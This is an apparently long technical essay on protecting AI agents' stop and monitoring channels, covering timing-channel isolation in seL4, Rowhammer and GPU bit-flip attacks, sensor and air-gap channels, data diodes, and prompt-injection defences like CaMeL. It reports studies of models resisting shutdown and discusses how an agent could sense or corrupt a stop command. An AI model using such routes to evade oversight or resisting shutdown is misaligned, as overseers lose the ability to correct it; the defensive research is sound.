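Most of these repairs close one leak after somebody has found it. Time protection, which Ge and colleagues built into an experimental version of seL4, tries to remove the sharing that causes the leaks. It has three main steps:

1. *Partition the large caches.* These caches place data according to its physical address, so the operating system can give each partition memory that occupies a different part of the cache. Engineers call the parts colours. A cache of size S has S/(wP) colours, where P is the size of a memory page and w is the number of places where the cache can put a given piece of data.
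2. *Flush what cannot be partitioned.* Whenever the processor switches partitions, the operating system clears the first-level caches, the TLB and the branch predictors.
3. *Pad the switch.* Flushing takes longer if the cache contains changed data. The operating system therefore waits until a fixed worst-case time has passed before it starts the next partition.

The 256 KiB second-level cache on Ge and colleagues' Intel processor had eight colours, given w = 8 and 4 KiB pages. The 32 KiB first-level data cache had only one colour, so it needed flushing. Padding is a form of Lampson's masking because it makes every switch take the same time, whatever the previous program did.

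The kernel also needs partitioning. When two partitions had separate colours but shared a copy of the kernel, one could send the other 395 bits per second through its choice of kernel calls. Ge and colleagues gave each partition its own copy. They also blocked each partition's interrupts during the others' turns, so an agent's timer cannot interrupt the control software's turn.

To measure leakage, they ran a sender and a receiver that cooperated and calculated how much the receiver learned per round, in thousandths of a bit. Random noise can look like a small leak, so they also calculated the most that noise alone would be likely to produce. These are their results for the Intel processor:

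| Channel | Unprotected | With time protection | Noise limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| First-level instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| Branch target buffer | 1,500 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Branch history buffer | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Shared kernel code | 790 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Timer interrupts | 902 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

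Ge and colleagues treat any leak below 1 millibit per round as negligible because their tool could not measure it reliably. Only the second-level cache still had a definite leak, of 50.5 millibits per round, or one bit in about 20 rounds. Turning off the data prefetcher reduced it to 6.4 millibits. They suspect the rest came from the instruction prefetcher, which nobody can turn off on that processor. On an older Arm processor, time protection closed every channel of this kind that they tested.

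The tests used simple signals, so the figures are better evidence of whether a leak exists than of how much a skilled attacker could extract. The tests in which programs take turns also exclude the interconnect. To prevent a partition from deliberately leaking information, Ge and colleagues have to assume that there is only one core or that all cores switch partitions together.

Before padding, a switch took about 30 microseconds, or 0.3% of a 10-millisecond turn. Clearing every cache instead would have taken 3 to 4%. Giving each program only part of the cache slows programs more. With half the cache and padded switches, a set of test programs ran 3.4% slower on average on the Intel processor and 1.1% slower on the Arm one, with a worst case of about 11%.

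For a stop command, padding replaces a delay that the agent can vary with a fixed one of about 60 microseconds.

### What the hardware has to provide

An operating system can flush only what the processor provides a way to flush. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) sets out two requirements. The hardware must be able to reset every component whose past could affect future timing, except for the data that programs need to continue. The duration of the whole switch, including the reset, must also not depend on what ran before.

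They added an instruction called fence.t to CVA6, a simple processor core whose design is public. CVA6 uses RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. The table shows the leakage through one version of CVA6's first-level data cache, again in thousandths of a bit per round.

| Defence | Leakage | Noise limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,629 | 0.5 |
| Existing instructions only | 1,165 | 0.5 |
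| Flush the well-known components | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Flush a longer list of components | 248.4 | 10.0 |
| Reset everything except the programs' own data | 21.9 | 27.8 |

Without a defence, a program could leak a 256-bit encryption key in less than a third of a second. Flushing the well-known components left a small channel through less obvious parts, such as the circuit that generates pseudo-random numbers for the cache. When Wistoff and colleagues flushed these parts too, a larger leak sometimes appeared. The flush signal reached different components at different times, so information could survive by moving from a component that had not yet been cleared into one that had.

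Resetting everything by default closed all the tested channels. It also removes the need for a complete list of leaky components inside the core, which partly avoids the problem that worried Lampson. Designers still have to identify the data that programs need, which was fairly easy on CVA6 but may be harder on more complex processors.

A reset without padding made matters worse in one respect, because its duration revealed how much data the previous program had changed. This leaked almost 8 bits per switch, the most the test could measure. The longest switch took 21,755 cycles, so Wistoff and colleagues padded every switch to 22,000. At a billion cycles and a thousand switches per second, the overhead is about 2.1%. A simpler type of cache that never holds unsaved changes reduces this to 0.3%. The added hardware increased the core's area by less than half a percent.

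*fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) extended the method to OpenC910, a faster core that can execute instructions out of order, and reduced performance by 1.0%. These results suggest that overhead is not the main obstacle, at least for protection inside a single core. But both results come from research modifications of open designs, and companies run their agents on commercial server processors.

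### The state of the proof

Measurements can reveal a leak but cannot prove that none exists. Proving this is difficult because manufacturers don't publish exactly how their caches and predictors work, so nobody can calculate the timing of every step.

*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* avoids this by tracking the set of memory addresses the kernel might touch, without predicting the order. If the set is {1, 2}, the proof covers every possible sequence of reads and writes to those two addresses. The set may be larger than necessary as long as it stays inside the current partition's share of memory.

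The paper's main theorem is conditional. Suppose that:

- the kernel already keeps partitions' data confidential, even when the set of touched addresses counts as something a partition can observe;
- each operation touches only addresses belonging to the current partition; and
- every switch flushes and pads correctly.

Confidentiality then extends to the caches, other hidden state and the clock. The theorem is machine-checked, but researchers still have to prove that seL4 meets the conditions and that the hardware behaves as the model requires. The theorem covers a single core without hyperthreading, and partitions that are not allowed to communicate.

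*Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026), presented at the seL4 Summit in September, reports that the definition of time protection is complete, but that none of the five stages needed to apply it to seL4 is finished.

| Stage | Goal | State in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Prove time protection for the kernel's specification | In progress, mostly connected to the conditional theorem |
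| B | Carry the result down towards the C code | Early work on a new approach |
| C | Prove time protection for the C code | Depends on A and B |
| D | Build one-way communication that doesn't leak through timing | Prototypes tested, new hardware in development |
| E | Prove that this communication is secure | Planned |

The first approach to stage A failed because it recorded each address as the kernel touched it. Many of seL4's existing proofs rely on memory reads changing nothing, so they broke once every read also updated a record. After the team repaired some of them, more than 685 breakages remained, about half in the information-flow proofs. The team also expected more breakages at the levels closer to the C code, which touch addresses that the specification does not mention.

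The new approach fixes the set of permitted addresses in advance. The team must then prove that the kernel never references an address outside that set. Reading memory once again leaves the model's state unchanged, so the old proofs can remain largely as they are.

### Why one-way communication is harder

Stages A to C cover only total isolation, but a correction channel has to carry information. Suppose the agent writes its logs to a page that a monitor can read, and the monitor has no permission to send anything back. Reading the page can still evict some of the agent's data from the second-level cache. The agent's next access to that data is then slower, so the agent can infer that somebody has read the logs.

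The one-way arrangement for sending a stop command has a similar problem. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* points out that how long a notification takes to send depends on the state of the receiver's part of the cache. The agent can therefore slightly change how long the control software takes to notify it. This should be harmless if the control software's decisions don't depend on time, but if the software gives up on a message after a time limit, a small delay could change what it does.

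Padding the notification to a fixed length does not solve this, because the addresses the kernel accesses while sending also depend on the receiver, and those accesses leave traces in the sender's first-level cache.

Sison describes three methods that Varun Sethu tested on seL4 for sharing data in one direction:

- **Copying.** The kernel copies each page from the sender's memory to the receiver's when it switches partitions. This closed the channels but added about 19 to 34% overhead per page.
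- **Reserving colours.** Shared memory gets its own part of the cache. This wastes space, because typical Arm boards have only 16 colours.
- **Flushing by prefetch.** The kernel loads known data into the cache to push out whatever was there. This still leaks when the shared memory is too large, because the cache chooses what to replace in a way that looks random.

Prefetching is also almost impossible to verify without knowing the cache's replacement rule, which manufacturers rarely publish. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* found that if the rule is unknown, no sequence of ordinary memory accesses can reliably put the cache into a known state. Ge and colleagues used prefetching for the small amount of data that their kernel copies still shared. The problem can be avoided for this data because it is public and the kernel always reads it in the same order, but a monitor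 reading an agent's logs has no such fixed pattern.

Sison's team has therefore turned to a research RISC-V system whose last-level cache can flush one partition at a time, and is now adding the padding this flush needs. Stage E will also need a more precise security policy than the all-or-nothing one in the older seL4 proofs, because a monitor must receive the agent's logs without revealing through the cache that it has read them.

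## Memory faults, signals and other physical coupling

Processor designers added caches and branch predictors on purpose, so engineers can at least try to list them. Programs and machines also affect one another through electric charge, voltage, heat, sound and radio waves, which formal models mostly leave out. The seL4 Foundation therefore says its proofs assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware and that it runs within its operating conditions.

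A machine-checked proof covers every run of a model, but it applies to a physical machine only if each step of the machine matches a step of the model. The proof for the stop button with the two-tick timer relied on the agent's messages changing only the mailbox. This is true by construction in the model, where the mailbox and the timer are separate variables. In a memory chip, they may occupy neighbouring rows of capacitors. If heavy use of the mailbox disturbs the timer's row, one flipped bit can turn a timer value of 1 (binary 01) into 3 (binary 11) and postpone the cut by two ticks. The proof still holds for the model, but it no longer applies to the chip. Engineers can add the effect to the model only after someone has discovered it.

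Here too, effects that change something on the protected side threaten a stop command more than leaks do. An agent that senses heat from a busy control computer may learn that a stop is coming, but the stop still arrives. An effect that alters memory, voltage or a sensor reading can change the command.

### Circuits that evolved around their wiring

Two experiments with evolving circuits show that a search can exploit physical effects that nobody specified. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the first, from 1996. Thompson used a chip with logic cells that software can rewire. Starting from 50 random configurations of a block of 100 cells, an evolutionary algorithm loaded each one onto the chip, measured how well it distinguished a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, and bred new configurations from the best. The circuit had no clock for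 timing the tones, and many people thought the task impossible. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit distinguished the tones without visible error.

Thompson then froze cells at constant values to find out which ones the circuit needed. It needed only 32. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet freezing them made the circuit work worse. Freezing one of them degraded it severely, even though that cell's logic output was not connected to anything. Thompson suspected that the cells were interacting through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. A proof based on the wiring diagram could have shown that these cells had no influence on the output, even though they did on the physical chip.

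The circuit was also fragile. It worked over the 10 °C temperature range in which it had evolved, but faltered when Thompson warmed it with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. On a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. After 100 more generations of evolution there, it performed perfectly again.

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002) reports an attempt to evolve an oscillator from ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. Half of the 20 runs produced one. Some other circuits didn't oscillate steadily but still scored well, because they had become radio receivers that used the board's printed tracks as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. They could score well this way because the scoring rule rewarded a strong output even if it was noise. In related experiments, some circuits worked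 only while an oscilloscope was attached, and some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

The researchers also simulated the successful oscillators, including all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuits. The simulated versions did not oscillate, so the simulation left out something the real circuits relied on.

Neither experiment shows that present AI systems find such effects. Both searches set the connections of a physical circuit directly and used scores of its physical behaviour. Thompson's took roughly 250,000 trials of five seconds each. Developers usually train language models on scores computed from text or task results, and the models run on digital hardware designed to suppress analogue effects. However, the experiments do weaken the reassuring argument that a system must understand a physical effect before it can come to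 depend on it.

Evolution also needs frequent feedback, but real stop commands are rare. A company that ran thousands of automated shutdown drills and let the outcomes affect the agent's training would provide that feedback. An agent that can write programs may not need to search, since researchers have published many of the effects described below.

### Reading one row and changing another

DRAM, the usual kind of main memory, stores each bit as charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory has to refresh every row, typically every 64 milliseconds in the DDR3 memory common in the early 2010s. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) demonstrated an effect called Rowhammer, in which repeatedly opening one row makes cells in nearby rows leak faster, until some lose their data before the next refresh.

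"Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them" (Kim et al., 2014) reports that repeatedly accessing one row of DRAM can flip bits in nearby rows. The fault appeared in 110 of 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. As few as 139,000 accesses caused an error, which takes 7 milliseconds at about 50 nanoseconds per access, well within the refresh period. In the worst module, one cell in 1,700 was susceptible.

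Kim and colleagues note that this breaks two rules, that reading should not change any data and that writing should change data only at the address written to. Kernel designers depend on both. seL4's integrity theorem limits what an agent can write, but an agent could cause these errors by reading its own memory, which no sensible policy forbids. The test program Kim and colleagues used needed no special permissions.

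Manufacturers responded with target row refresh, in which the memory tracks heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. The tracker can follow only a few rows at a time, and researchers have repeatedly found access patterns that evade it. DDR5, the current generation of main memory, at first seemed much safer. According to *TFL* (2026), the first successful attack on it, ZenHammer, worked on only one of ten modules.

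Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026), in *Phoenix*, worked out how the defences in DDR5 memory operate and caused bit flips on all 15 devices they tested. On a production computer with default settings, they gained full administrator control in as little as 109 seconds. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that error correction built into the chips didn't stop the attack. SK Hynix made all 15 devices, according to SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5*, so the success rate may not hold for other brands.

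The attack works less often outside the laboratory. For *FlippyRAM*, Heckel, Sayadi and colleagues distributed an automatic test to volunteers and collected 1,006 sets of results from 822 computers. Bits flipped in 126 of the sets, or 12.5%. In 553 cases, however, the tools could not work out how the computer arranged its memory, which they needed to know before attacking. A computer without flips may therefore still be vulnerable. A 12.5% success rate from fully automatic software is already high when the target is a correction channel.

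The most promising fix is to count how often the computer opens each memory row, instead of tracking only a few suspicious rows. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes PRAC, a standard for doing this that alerts the system when a count gets too high. Future memory will support PRAC, but current DDR5 systems do not and rely on defences that only make an attack less likely to succeed. Google also warns that encrypting memory offers no valuable protection unless the computer can detect changes to the encrypted data. Without that check, a flipped bit could still corrupt a stop command, even though encryption keeps the command secret.

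Attached devices can also flip bits in memory. *Thunderhammer* (2025) examines this for hardware connected through PCIe (the usual internal connector for expansion cards) or a Thunderbolt port.

### Graphics memory

*GPUHammer* (2025) extended Rowhammer attacks to graphics processors. It reported only about 16 bit flips per gigabyte on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card that some cloud companies rent out, but these were enough to reduce an AI model's accuracy.

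In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used bit flips on the same card to change the tables that control which memory a program can access. An unprivileged program could then read and change other programs' data on the card. By altering a single branch instruction in a shared mathematics library, they cut AI models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. A monitor damaged this way would keep running and producing verdicts, so the operator might not notice anything wrong.

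They also took control of the host computer even though its IOMMU limited which memory the card could reach, because the host's driver trusted data that the card was allowed to write. In their tests, they assumed that the card's error correction was off. That was the default at two cloud providers they checked, partly because error correction can slow a card by up to 10%.

Nvidia recommended turning on error correction, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) then showed in *GPUThor* that this was not enough. With error correction off, they measured between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards. The correction code can repair one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detect two, but three flips can pass as valid data. In the small part of each card's memory that they examined, 387 blocks had two flips and two blocks had three.

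With error correction on, the A6000 crashed about once an hour. Recovery can take up to 20 minutes on a cloud system, and a monitor on that card would be down during that time. Lin and colleagues also gained control of the host, after about four days of preparation. In one version, an error slipped past the correction code. In another, the card detected the error but kept running for about 10 milliseconds, long enough for the attack to succeed on a host whose IOMMU was off. Designers of any stop triggered by detection have to consider what can happen before the stop takes effect.

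The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that Nvidia issued a security notice in August 2026. Administrators can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, but Lin and colleagues found that the card's counter largely stops counting after a few thousand errors. They recommend stronger error correction or counting accesses to each memory row.

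They found no flips on the cards they tested with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the kind in most large data-centre accelerators. This is reassuring for now, but it doesn't prove that the cells are independent. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) reports a related effect in all four HBM2 chips tested, with disturbance causing 1.6 to 2.4 times as many flips as leaving the chips idle. The tests suspended refresh for one to four seconds, far longer than normal operation allows, so they show a physical weakness but not a practical attack.

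### Power and clock supplies

A digital circuit gives correct results only if its signals settle before the next clock tick. Lowering the voltage makes them settle more slowly, and speeding up the clock leaves them less time. Either can make a processor calculate the wrong answer, for example when it checks whether a command's signature is valid.

Modern processors let software adjust their voltage and clock frequency to save energy. *CLKSCREW* (Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo, 2017) used this on a phone to cause errors inside a protected area that even the phone's operating system should not have been able to disturb. *Plundervolt* (Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, 2020) did the same to Intel's protected enclaves by changing only the voltage. Both attacks needed high privileges on the physical machine, which an agent inside a virtual machine normally lacks, even if it is the administrator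 there.

Intel's repair let computer owners disable software control of the voltage. In *VoltPillager*, Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues (2021) got around it with a device costing about $30, connected to the motherboard. The protection still requires a steady voltage, so it now depends on keeping people from opening the computer's case.

### Sensors

The observation path may begin with a physical measurement, such as a temperature or a robot arm's acceleration. A digital signature can show that nobody changed a reading after the sensor produced it, but not that the sensor responded only to what it was supposed to measure. In their survey, *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020) regard the conversion from a physical quantity to an electrical one as impossible to authenticate.

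Microphones respond to light. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues (2020) used a laser to send voice commands to smart speakers from up to 110 metres away. An emergency stop that accepts spoken commands would have to allow for this. In *WALNUT*, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017) tested 20 models of accelerometer, a motion sensor, and found that sound could bias the output of 75% of them and control the output of 65%.

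Most such attacks need a person with equipment nearby. But *WALNUT* also reports steering a toy car by playing a music file through a phone's speaker, which disturbed the phone's accelerometer. An agent that controls a loudspeaker near a sensor already has the equipment for this kind of attack. Filters and shielding help, and so does a second sensor that works on a different principle, since one signal is unlikely to distort both readings in the same way.

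### Machines with no connection

An air gap separates a computer from every network. Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University have shown many ways for data to cross one. In *AirHopper* (2014), a computer's display cable acted as a radio transmitter and sent up to 60 bytes per second to a phone as far as 7 metres away. In *BitWhisper* (2015), two computers up to 40 centimetres apart exchanged up to 8 bits per hour, with one heating up to send data and the other reading its own temperature sensors to receive it.

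Even the slower channel could leak the single bit needed to reveal that a stop is coming in under eight minutes. But in both experiments the researchers had installed software at the receiving end to detect the signal. Heat from the agent's server can't control a computer that has no program for interpreting temperatures as commands. Air-gap channels therefore threaten the secrecy of a stop much more than its integrity, unless somebody has already infected the control computer.

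| Assumption | Measured result | Access required | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory cells are independent | Flips on 15 of 15 DDR5 devices, and up to 377,000 per gigabyte on graphics cards | An ordinary program on the same memory | Count accesses to every row, or use separate memory | Current DDR5 systems lack the counters |
| Power and clock are stable | Wrong results inside protected areas of phone and Intel processors | Privileged software, or a person with a device on the motherboard | Disable software control of voltage | Anyone who can open the case |
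| Sensors report only what they should measure | False voice commands from 110 metres, and sound that biased 75% of accelerometer models | A person with a laser or speaker, or software that controls a nearby speaker | Filters, shielding, a second kind of sensor | The measurement itself cannot carry a signature |
| Disconnected machines do not communicate | 60 bytes per second over 7 metres, and 8 bits per hour over 40 centimetres | Cooperating software at both ends | Distance, shielding, fewer receivers | Infected equipment that people carry across |

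### What software can do alone

The access column matters most when the possible attacker is a program. Only Rowhammer lets an ordinary program change somebody else's memory without special privileges or a person's help. Several of the most serious Rowhammer results required the attacker to share a memory chip or graphics card with the target. Moving the control software to its own computer removes that opportunity, and is a more reliable defence than making attacks on shared memory less likely to succeed.

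Whether an agent can carry out attacks on power depends on how the company runs it. The cloud company controls the voltage on a rented virtual machine, but the agent may control it on a physical server where it is the administrator. Attacks that involve placing a device on a motherboard or aiming a laser at a window require someone to be physically present. An agent with a budget might hire someone, but that person could refuse or report the request.

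### One-way optical links

Separate computers still have to exchange logs and commands. A data diode is a link that carries information in only one direction. In the optical version, a light source at the sending end shines down a fibre to a detector at the receiving end, which has no light source to send anything back. *Secure Data Export and Auditing Using Data Diodes* (Jones and Bowersox, 2006) proposes such links for publishing election results from counting computers, with hardware simple enough for outsiders to inspect. Checking that a device contains one light source and one detector is far easier than checking the software of a two-way network.

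The diode's direction determines what it protects. If the company installs one from the control computer to the mechanism that stops the maintenance agent, the agent cannot send anything back along that fibre to alter commands at their source. The mechanism still needs its own protection from the agent.

A second diode could carry logs from the agent's server to a separate monitoring computer. The agent then couldn't learn through the link whether anyone had read them. It couldn't learn this from a shared cache either, because the two computers don't have one. But the diode doesn't block harmful log entries, which can mislead the operator or exploit a fault in the program that displays them.

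The two diodes together form a loop:

agent → log diode → monitor → operator → command diode → stopping mechanism → agent

Each link is one-way, but as with intransitive noninterference, this only ensures that the agent's influence takes the intended route through the operator.

One-way links also have the practical drawback that the receiver can't acknowledge a message. If each copy of a stop command has an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of getting lost, sending three copies reduces the chance of losing all of them to one in a million. Sending more copies doesn't help if the fibre breaks, because they are all lost. The operator can look for confirmation in the logs, but the agent may be able to falsify those, so a separate power meter on the server would be better evidence.

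*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) describes a device that sits between two systems and returns acknowledgements to the sender, but randomises their timing so that they reveal little about the receiver. The acknowledgements make delivery more reliable but still leak a little information back to the sender. For a stop command, this leak may be acceptable if the acknowledgement can only confirm receipt and the control computer never waits for it.

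A diode controls only its own fibre, so two computers in the same rack may still share heat, vibration and a power supply. They need some distance between them and separate power. They also need maintenance, and an isolated computer's software updates have to be brought in from outside. The Stuxnet malware reached Iran's isolated uranium enrichment plant on equipment that people carried in. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes how the malware recorded normal sensor readings and replayed them while it interfered with the machinery, so the operators had no reason to stop it.

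## Shared inputs and shared services in deployed AI agents

A data diode can carry a command to a machine without letting any data return. With many deployed agents, however, the operator types "stop" into the same conversation that holds the agent's task, the documents it has opened and the output of its tools. The model then has to read the message and act on it.

Conventional programs keep instructions and data apart with types, call boundaries and access checks. A language model receives both as one sequence of tokens. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, write this input as

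z = concat(trusted instructions, untrusted observations)

and point out that the model computes its next token from all of z. A developer can put markers around a document and add a warning that it contains only data. The markers are more tokens in the sequence, and nothing in the model's arithmetic forces the influence of the marked text to zero.

Suppose the maintenance agent has read a forum post claiming that messages about stopping are part of a drill. Noninterference would require the agent to treat "stop" the same way whether or not it had read the post, and no mechanism ensures this. Security researchers call planting text like this indirect prompt injection. The agent's own notes are also part of the sequence it reads, so what it wrote an hour ago can affect how it treats the operator now.

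Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) found in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* that models obeyed an instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

*ShutdownMod* (2026) tested seven models and found that the rate of non-compliance with shutdown requests reached 11.7% for one model and stayed at or below 0.3% for GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5. Researchers dispute whether such failures show self-preservation or only ambiguous instructions. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cautions that avoiding shutdown does not demonstrate a self-preservation objective. The dispute matters little for a command path, because the stop fails either way. Obeying stop requests in text is also risky, since requests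 planted in task data halted Gemini 3.1 Pro in 26 of 32 cases.

### Labels and checks around the model

Designers have responded by enforcing the separation in the software around the model. They use information-flow control, with labels like those a compiler checks in programs with endorsement steps, but they track the labels while the agent is running. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind from Microsoft. Its labels record whether data is trusted and who may read it. When a model reads several items, its context takes the most restrictive combination of their labels, so one untrusted item makes the whole context untrusted. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read anything derived from both.

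Before each tool call, an ordinary program compares the labels with a policy. If the maintenance agent has read the forum post, the policy can block its request to restart a production server, regardless of the model's reasoning.

This rule alone would prevent an agent from doing much after it reads its first web page. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables. The planning model sees a variable's name and can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. If the plan depends on the contents, a second, "quarantined" model with no tools reads them and returns an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The policy may endorse a yes-or-no answer for a trusted decision because untrusted text can influence it by at most one bit.

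Even a one-bit output can matter. If a quarantined model reads the agent's logs and outputs only whether to alert the operator, a misleading log entry can prevent the alert.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, makes its plan before processing any untrusted text. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program in restricted Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and sends untrusted text to a quarantined model. The interpreter also records each value's sources and permitted readers, and checks both before a tool runs.

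The result is control-flow integrity, which means untrusted text cannot add steps to the plan. The text can still determine which of the existing steps run, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges. For example, if the program installs a patch when the vendor's page describes it as safe and waits otherwise, whoever controls the page decides whether the program installs the patch.

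### Guarantees and lost usefulness

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which requires any sequence of steps the agent performs to produce the same public results when run on data that differs only in its secrets. The agent's choice of steps may still depend on a secret, and the model does not cover timing. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive because it would forbid almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret.

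CaMeL came without a comparable theorem, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies two ways data can have effects that CaMeL's labels miss. The interpreter updates labels only along the path a program takes, although the path not taken can also reveal information. The loop that retries failed programs runs outside the interpreter, so whether the policy blocked each attempt can also leak information.

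Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, and proved noninterference for every program written in it. They verified the proof with the Lean proof checker. The theorem compares probabilities because models answer partly at random. Suppose an agent that has read one web page approves a change 60% of the time and rejects it 40% of the time, and that these verdicts count as trusted output.

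- A different page may change this to 60% approval, 20% rejection and 20% never finishing. A single distribution, 60% and 40%, is at least as large as both, so the theorem permits the difference.
- A different page may not change it to 40% approval and 60% rejection. Covering both cases would take 60% + 60% = 120%, and probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%.

As with progress-insensitive noninterference, untrusted text may keep the agent from finishing, even when its job is to carry out a stop command. For programs that endorse untrusted data, the guarantee protects only secrets.

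Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted attacks. All the rows below are for the banking tasks. The first three come from Costa and colleagues, and the last three come from Garby and colleagues, who used a newer model.

| Design | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | GPT-4o | 98.8% | 48 |
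| Ordinary agent with label checks | GPT-4o | 37.5% | 0 |
| FIDES with label checks | GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0 |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| LLMbda agent, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |

There are only 16 banking tasks, so the gap between 66.7% and 75% is well within the margin of error. Turning on checks in an ordinary agent lowers performance by much more than that. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

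CaMeL reduces task completion less for better models. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which one agent delegates work to four others, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL cut completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Newer designs also relax some restrictions. The design in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a quarantined model call tools, but uses labels to limit which ones it can call after reading untrusted data. Both this design and CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks in the Slack tasks.

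Labels tend to spread until they cover nearly everything, which researchers call label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this in networks of agents, without using language models. Direct links between agents slowed the spread because fewer intermediaries handled sensitive data. Dividing the work among more agents also slowed it, but the number of links to monitor could then grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement stopped the spread altogether. Gregory and colleagues conclude that practical systems also need ways to remove labels, and each removal is a judgement that cannot be checked using the labels.

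### Agents that instruct other agents

Agents that are each proven secure can still be insecure together when they give one another work, for much the same reason as in the Hughie, Dewey and Louie example. A CaMeL agent trusts its user's instructions. If its user is another agent, those instructions may contain text from a web page, which the CaMeL agent then treats as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, if agents can freely pass on the results of their tools, no hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted source has control-flow integrity as a whole.

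The repair gives each agent two inputs, one for trusted instructions and one for data, and an interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the repair. The same weakness would affect a company that sends "stop" to a coordinating agent and relies on it to tell the others.

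### Noninterference in AgentSecBench

Goguen and Meseguer's definition requires identical outputs, which is too strict for a model that answers at random and is supposed to use what it reads. Alpay and Alpay restate it for a single forbidden event, such as a call to a banned tool. Let O be a document that an attacker has written and O₀ a harmless version. Let L be the information the policy allows the agent to take from a document. The agent satisfies the property if, for every efficient attacker,

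|Pr(forbidden event given O) − Pr(forbidden event given O₀)| ≤ ε whenever L(O) = L(O₀).

The agent may use the document's permitted contents, but the attacker's additions must not change the probability of the forbidden event by more than ε. If the event is that the agent keeps working after a stop, ε limits how much planted text can raise the probability of that happening. It doesn't limit how often the agent would ignore a stop without the planted text.

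The benchmark has 576 runs on two small models, and half of the runs are harmless controls. It tests each defence against 48 attacks. The last column gives the share of attacks in which the defence removed the forbidden text before the model could read it.

| Defence | Forbidden outputs in 48 attacks | Forbidden text removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 21 | 0% |
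| Filter for suspicious phrases | 2 | 54% |
| Removing banned tool names | 3 | 33% |
| Removing records the user may not see | 16 | 33% |
| Combined | 0 | 100% |

A difference of three runs does not show that markers make matters worse, but nothing suggests that they helped. The test looks for exact strings, so it would miss a paraphrased secret. The distinction between asking a model to respect a boundary and enforcing one also applies to larger models, though the rates may not.

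Alpay and Alpay also bound the chance that a forbidden action takes place:

risk ≤ r · (q · p + (1 − q) · δ).

Here q is the chance that the forbidden text reaches the model, p is the chance that the model proposes the action after seeing the text, δ is the chance that it proposes the action without seeing the text, and r is the chance that a final check misses the proposed action. With q = 0.1, p = 0.4, δ = 0.001 and r = 0.01, the risk is about 4 in 10,000.

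### Protection from outsiders and from the agent

That calculation assumes an honest model misled by someone else. If the agent itself aims at the forbidden action, p and δ can both be 1, and the bound becomes r. Cleaning the input then doesn't help, and the final check is the only protection. r may also be higher than in tests, because the agent can look for proposals that the check misses.

FIDES and CaMeL both assume that the model can be trusted. In FIDES, Costa and colleagues also treat the user's messages and the tool descriptions as trusted. In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the plan. If the plan included a step that switched off the operator's dashboard, control-flow integrity would still hold, because the step did not come from untrusted text.

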